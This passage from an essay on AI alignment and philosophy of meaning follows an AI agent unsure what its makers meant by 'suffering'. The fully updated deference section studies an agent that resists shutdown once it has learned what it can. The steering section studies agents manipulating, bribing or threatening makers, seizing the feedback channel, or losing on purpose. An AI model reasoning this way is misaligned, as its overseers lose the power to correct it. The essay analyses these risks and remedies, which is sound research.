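But the surveys are poor evidence about how fast reasoning works. The 2020 survey invited philosophers from many more departments than the first, and in the eleven years between them some philosophers retired and others replaced them. The totals can therefore change without anyone changing their mind, or stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. Bourget and Chalmers also chose questions that philosophers still argue about, so they probably left out anything that reasoning had already settled. Opinion can also be a bad guide to how close an answer is. Surveys of mathematicians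 in 2009 and 2020 would have found the Riemann hypothesis unproved both times, with no sign that a proof was six years away.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look instead at how many months they have spent on a question, how often their view has changed, and how much the changes affected what they should do. If the fish agent has thought about its two readings for a year and changed its view three times, it might estimate a roughly one in four chance of another change in each further month.

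Christian Tarsney has objected that frequent changes of view may be a sign of overconfidence rather than progress. The agent can check for this by looking at where the changes led. Its thinking may be making progress if it moved to reading 2 early and has stayed there through several new arguments. If it has gone back and forth and ended up where it started, it will probably change its mind again after another month of thought without getting any closer to an answer.

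## What waiting is worth when nothing makes one reading correct

An agent that has gone back and forth between two readings for years may be slow, or there may be no fact about which reading is correct. Field thought that "mass" partially referred to two quantities, so some questions about it had no answer. Other philosophers have argued that such questions are much more common.

### Rival translations and empty questions

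W. V. Quine made the most sweeping case that nothing makes one reading correct in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has studied. Whenever a rabbit runs past, the speakers say "gavagai", so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since anyone who sees a rabbit sees those too. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the linguist would have to use the local word for "same", which a rival translator can take to mean "belongs to the same animal as". With enough adjustments of this kind, both translations fit everything the speakers say or would say.

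Quine concluded that neither translation is correct. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he meant that there is no fact for the linguist to discover, not just that the fact is hard to discover. People learn a language from what other people observably do, so he thought meaning consisted only of speakers' dispositions to respond. Anyone who thinks that meanings depend partly on how the brain works will reject that inference. Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that nobody has yet stated the thesis adequately, and that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high.

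Quine's rabbit example also has less bearing on decisions than the fish agent's problem. Someone who has promised to protect the gavagai from foxes will do the same thing on every translation, but the two readings of "suffering" call for different programmes. For the same reason, the two readings are easier to tell apart by Quine's own standard, which is what speakers are disposed to say. If all the makers would say that an injured trout with no distress state isn't suffering, that disposition favours reading 2. The question has no answer by his standard only if the makers would hesitate, disagree, or answer differently depending on how the agent described the trout. People who have never thought about fish seem quite likely to do so.

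Derek Parfit gave a gentler argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a club stops meeting, and years later a few of its members start one with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club or founded a new one just like it? Unless the old rules covered the case, we could know everything that happened and still have no answer. Parfit called such questions empty, because the possible answers are only different descriptions of the same events.

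Parfit thought that questions about a person's survival could be empty too. In one of his examples, surgeons replace some of his cells to make the person who wakes up more like Greta Garbo. If they replace very few, that person is still Parfit, and if they replace all of them, he is gone. Somewhere in between, nobody can say whether he has survived, and Parfit thought that nobody would be missing any fact. He recommended asking what we care about instead. A patient who will keep half his memories and plans can decide how much that matters to him without deciding whether he will survive.

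This is good advice for people, who have other values to consult, but the fish agent has only the goal its makers put into words. If it stops asking whether the trout is suffering and asks how much damage signalling matters by itself, it again has a question that the goal doesn't settle.

### Lewis's reply

In the 1980s, David Lewis answered arguments like Quine's by proposing that usage is only part of what fixes a word's meaning. It also matters how natural each candidate meaning is, that is, how much the things it covers have in common. Rabbits have more in common than undetached rabbit parts, which include ears, livers and the left half of a foot. Lewis held that if two candidates fit usage equally well, the word refers to the more natural one. Speakers can therefore mean rabbits without having done anything to rule out rabbit parts.

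Lewis's proposal explains why nobody seriously worries about having misunderstood "rabbit" in this way, but it isn't obvious why similarities in nature should affect what people mean. An agent that found the proposal plausible would have some reason to keep studying biology, for the same reason as an agent that expects its goal to follow a clean counterpart in the new model. But naturalness settles the choice only when one candidate is clearly more natural than the others. Damage signalling and the distress state are both reasonably natural biological states, unlike a jumble such as "ears, livers and half a foot", so the proposal rules out silly translations much more easily than serious ones.

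### An agent with nothing left to learn

Suppose the fish agent has studied everything and thought everything through, and still gives each reading a probability of one half. Reading 1 scores an animal's condition as −d and reading 2 scores it as −s, so the agent's expected score is

−½d − ½s.

The agent now treats an injured trout with no distress state as half as bad as an injured mouse. From here on, it behaves exactly as if someone had given it this goal at the start. Programme C is worth 6 and the others are worth 5 each. By waiting, the agent would lose 1 and learn nothing, so it should adopt C today. If its final probability for reading 1 were above 0.6 or below 0.4, it should adopt A or B today instead.

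Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this point as the basis for an argument he calls the problem of fully updated deference. He was replying to people who hoped that an AI system unsure of its own goal would let its makers correct it or switch it off.

Their hope is reasonable if the agent believes its makers know which reading is correct. Suppose the fish agent's makers try to stop it and take over. The agent expects them to choose the programme that matches the correct reading but run it less well, so that the programme is worth 8 instead of 10. Stepping aside is then worth 8, compared with 6 for adopting C, so an agent with real doubts will step aside.

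Yudkowsky pointed out that the agent could instead keep the makers from stopping it, find out from them which reading is correct, and run the matching programme itself. That is worth 9 (10 less 1 for the delay), which beats stepping aside. This is true only if the agent's advantage over the makers in running the programme, here 2, is larger than the loss from the delay. The agent can foresee that once it has learned all it can from the makers, it will have no reason to let them take over, so it has a reason to protect itself now. Convincing the agent that it can learn nothing from its makers would not help, because it would then expect them to choose blindly between A and B and run the chosen programme less well than it would, which is worth only 4.

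If the makers meant one of the agent's readings, this need not end badly. But if they meant the reading missing from its list, on which an animal suffers to the extent that it would give something up to make its condition stop, the agent will collect all the evidence it can, settle on some mixture of readings 1 and 2, and treat the makers' protests as an obstacle. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that it should let them switch it off, because if it starts now it will never be sure it has the right colour. It asks them what the colour is, and when they say red, it goes ahead with filling the universe with paperclips.

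The same article records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on agents of this kind (not the Russell who wrote about Rita and the oracle). Stuart Russell agreed that an agent with nothing more to learn could maximise the average, but he expected it to act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing until then. He thought the paperclip AI was possible only if its designers had given every sensible goal a probability of zero. He also thought an agent whose goal was 0.1% off would probably still do far more for people than they could do for themselves. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. With any rule for learning values that people now know how to write, he expected the average at that point to be far from what people want.

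Ivan Vendrov, who defended the idea of agents that are unsure of their goals, thought the argument against it conflated several problems. Suppose the true goal is on the agent's list of possible goals. If the agent refuses to be stopped, it believes that people would achieve less of that goal without its help. If it is right, people should not want to stop it. If it is wrong, it has a false belief about the world, which an agent of any design can have. The remaining difficulties are writing a good list and building agents with accurate beliefs, and Vendrov saw neither as a problem about deference.

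Paul Christiano answered that researchers doubted they could write the list, or the rule for learning from evidence, well enough to give the right result even with unlimited data. They had hoped that an agent willing to accept correction would protect them from their mistakes. Yudkowsky's argument shows that an agent's doubt about its goal does not provide this protection once it has all the evidence, so they cannot simply assume the list is good. Christiano allowed that someone might still be hopeful if that point is far off.

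Christiano has the stronger argument about the makers' safety, since nobody needs protection from an agent that is sure to learn the right goal. But both of them assume there is a right goal to learn. If nothing makes either reading correct, no list of readings contains the true one, and the fish agent's "one half" is not an estimate of anything.

### Choosing when there is no truth to be unsure about

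Programme C looked attractive as insurance because the agent would get 6 whichever reading turned out to be correct, instead of risking 0. If neither reading is correct, it isn't clear what risk C insures against.

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, J. Robert G. Williams (2014) discusses a man called Alpha, who cares only about what happens to himself. Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet, an imaginary machine that Peter van Inwagen invented for this kind of puzzle. A person called Omega will walk out, and there will be no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs him a little now and will make Omega rich.

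| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If the machine had a 50% chance of killing him, Alpha could take averages. Investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. For the indeterminate case, Williams instead proposes that Alpha may choose any option that is best on at least one way of settling the question. Alpha should pick among those options arbitrarily, with a greater chance of picking an option the more ways of settling the question favour it. He may therefore invest or refuse, and if we could repeat the experiment with copies of him, some would invest and others would refuse.

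On this rule, the fish agent must not choose programme C. A is best on reading 1 and B is best on reading 2, so C is never best, and it would still be ruled out if it were worth 9.9 on both readings. Williams accepts this kind of result. Suppose a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and doctors can choose an excellent, expensive treatment, a mediocre, cheap one, or none. If they merely don't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment may be a sensible compromise. But if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, then under Williams's model the doctors must choose either the expensive treatment or none.

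It is hard to believe that an agent should give up a programme worth 9.9 on every reading for one worth 10 on one reading and nothing on the other. Williams doesn't claim to have proved that it should. He aims to show that arbitrary choice could be rational, and his argument is specifically about survival. Alpha would be treating Omega as someone else if he always refused to invest, and as himself if he always invested. Williams argues that investing only when the prize is large enough makes sense only on theories of vagueness that many philosophers reject. He also warns against assuming that every kind of indeterminacy calls for the same response. His later paper *Indeterminate Oughts* compares three families of theory about what to do when it is indeterminate what one ought to do, and concludes that it is too early to say which is right.

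The ban on C also depends on which readings count as ways of settling the question. The mammals the agent learned from fitted every weighted mixture of the two readings as well as either one. If "suffering" could just as well have meant an equal mix of the two, C is best on that reading, and Williams's rule allows it. If the mixtures are spread evenly between the two pure readings, C is best on 20% of them, and A and B are each best on 40%. Someone who agrees with Lewis might reply that a mixture is too unnatural to be what anyone meant, which would leave only the two pure readings and make C forbidden again.

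Adam Elga raised a puzzle about waiting that was also a problem for Williams's rule. Suppose better breeding stock will arrive next season and make any programme worth 1 more, even after the losses from delay. The agent knows that if it waits, it will choose between A and B at random. By reading 1, adopting A now is worth 10, while waiting is worth 6, the average of 11 and 1. By reading 2, adopting B now is worth 10, and waiting is again worth 6. Under the rule, the agent should therefore refuse to wait, although waiting would get it a better version of whichever programme it ended up with.

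Williams agrees that the agent should wait, and suggests several repairs. The simplest is to let the agent decide now what it will do next season, since "wait, then adopt A" is worth 11 by reading 1. A more ambitious repair is to treat the choice as a way of making up the agent's mind, so that an agent that acts on reading 1 then comes to believe it and stops consulting reading 2. This also prevents the agent from starting on A and later paying to switch to B, which would be worse on both readings than choosing B at the start.

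Without the new breeding stock, adopting A now is worth 10 on reading 1, and waiting and then adopting it is worth 9. The same is true of B on reading 2. So Williams's rule and averaging disagree about programme C, but neither gives the agent a reason to wait if nothing is going to change.

### Finding an answer and making one

The agent's makers could still decide what "suffering" covers, as people may have decided what "jade" covers. If they were going to meet next year to settle it, the agent might do well to wait, even though they would not be discovering what they had meant.

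Economists have studied the value of keeping options open for reasons like this. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. Someone booking a restaurant for next week might prefer fish to steak today, and still prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish. Kreps worked out when preferences between menus can be represented by a sum of the form

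V(M) = Σ_s max_{x ∈ M} u_s(x).

M is the menu, each s is a state the diner's tastes might be in next week, and u_s(x) is how good dish x would be in that state, multiplied by the weight the diner gives the state. The formula has the same structure as the expected maximum in Good's proof, with future tastes in place of evidence. The diner expects their tastes to change, and doesn't have to learn anything about the food or find out what their tastes were all along.

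If the makers are equally likely to settle on either reading, waiting until they do keeps both A and B available to the fish agent. Whether waiting is worth anything depends on whose preferences we use to score the result.

| What the agent does | Scored by the makers' later decision | Scored by the agent's present half-and-half goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts C now | 6 | 6 |
| Waits, then adopts C anyway | 5 | 5 |
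| Waits, then adopts the programme that matches the decision | 9 | 4 |

If we score waiting by the agent's later decision, it is worth as much as it would be if the agent were going to get perfect evidence, but it is a waste if we score it by the agent's present goal.

Armstrong's agent used its present uncertainty to score what it would do after being told whether to bake cakes or kill people. This was a mistake, because it would have known by then which was right. It is less clear that the fish agent would be wrong to stick to its present goal. People who know they will become more selfish with age don't usually think they should start acting selfishly now. But the agent's makers may have intended their later decisions to count. If they said, in effect, "reduce suffering, and we'll tell you what that covers when hard cases come up", then their decision is part of the goal. Whether they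 intended this is a fact about them that the agent could look for.

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell offer a test for whether someone has found an answer or made one. They argue that a person's values are real only in the way that fictional characters are. They imagine a computer-generated video of a squirgle, an object that exists only on the screen. Viewers can still learn about it. They may notice a scratch and correctly predict that it will be there later. For values, the screen is the stream of reward signals in a person's brain. A person has values to the extent that we can describe those signals compactly as the product of one consistent valuation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people's reward signals might not fit such a description, and that a sceptic who denied that people have values would then be right.

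Viewers who notice a feathery patch on the squirgle can check the earlier frames. If the patch is there too, they have learned something about the squirgle, and if it isn't, the squirgle has changed. Similarly, someone who believed they valued power, but then feels squeamish about hurting people to get it, may realise that they would always have felt this way. They have then learned something about their values, whereas ageing and pregnancy can change what a person values. The fish agent could apply the same test to its makers by asking whether they would have given the same answer about trout ten years ago.

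The test will not always give a clear result. A reader of the article brought up rats that normally avoid very salty food but seek it out when they are short of salt. We could say that their values changed, or that they valued a healthy balance of salt all along. Wentworth and Lorell think we should prefer whichever account describes the reward signals more compactly. If the two accounts do equally well, we can't use this standard to decide whether the values changed.

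Fiction also has gaps. The Harry Potter books don't mention what Harry had for breakfast on most days, and nothing makes one answer correct, though a new book could supply one. In 2007, after the last novel came out, J. K. Rowling said that she had always thought of Dumbledore, the headmaster, as gay. Readers can disagree about whether she reported a fact about him or added one. Similarly, a maker who had never thought about fish until that afternoon may be sincere in saying "of course I meant the distress state" and still be adding to the original meaning.

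### The temptation to steer the decision

An agent that treats the makers' future decision as the answer has a reason to influence it. Suppose programme B proves harder to run than expected, so it is worth only 7 under reading 2, while A is still worth 10 under reading 1. The agent would then score higher if the makers chose reading 1, and it would give up as much as 3 to switch their choice from reading 2.

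Armstrong lists ways an agent could do this without lying. It could ask its questions when people are tired, or put certain questions only to certain people. It could ask about simple cases first, chosen so that the obvious answers generalise in the direction it wants. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and send itself the answer. An agent that can get any decision it likes has no reason to wait for one, so it might as well adopt A today.

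Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can't gain from this kind of steering. In their main example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks first. Success is easier for bankers, so the banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1.

| What the child believes about its parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
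|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function R, after a history h of actions and observations, has the form

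P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where each μ is a possible environment. The environment then settles how likely each reward function is, and the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in. Learning is unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, on average, is the same whatever it does. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable.

In the last row of the table, the child asks its mother, even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 whichever career it ends up with, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her scores worse than asking the father under both reward functions. In a simulation where both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight to the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9, because it counted itself as undecided until it asked, but it got −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

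Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and its goal will be for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the opposite goal. The probability of each goal stays at one half, so the learning is unriggable, but the agent will make the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

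A decision that nobody has made yet can still meet the stricter condition, provided the agent can't affect it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with instructions in an envelope. If an agent must follow whatever someone will write there in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. If it must follow what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, writing its own instructions gains it nothing. The fish agent's makers could tell it to follow the decision they would have reached without it. The agent could then have good reason to wait for evidence about what that decision would have been, and no reason to pressure anyone. But the makers couldn't benefit from any good argument the agent gave them. And if they could easily have decided either way, the agent would be left with a probability for each reading that no evidence could change, and would have to average over the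 readings again.

Armstrong's earlier paper describes another remedy, which is to compensate the agent for changes of goal. When its utility function changes from u to v, its score becomes

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change).

The agent loses what it expects to get from the new goal and receives what it would have expected from the old one. Because of this compensation, it gains nothing by causing the change, preventing it or choosing its direction. The fish agent would not care whether the makers settled on the reading worth 10 or the one worth 7. But it would also have no motive to wait for their decision, because until the change came it would act as though its present goal were going to last forever. Programme C is worth 6 now and 5 after a delay, so the agent would adopt C permanently on the morning of the makers' meeting.

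The makers would then have to restrain the agent in some other way, such as by reserving the power to approve a programme. They might also want to keep the power to revise how it learns, since they cannot foresee every hard case. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid that, the makers would have to fix who decides, and how, before they know which cases will be hard.
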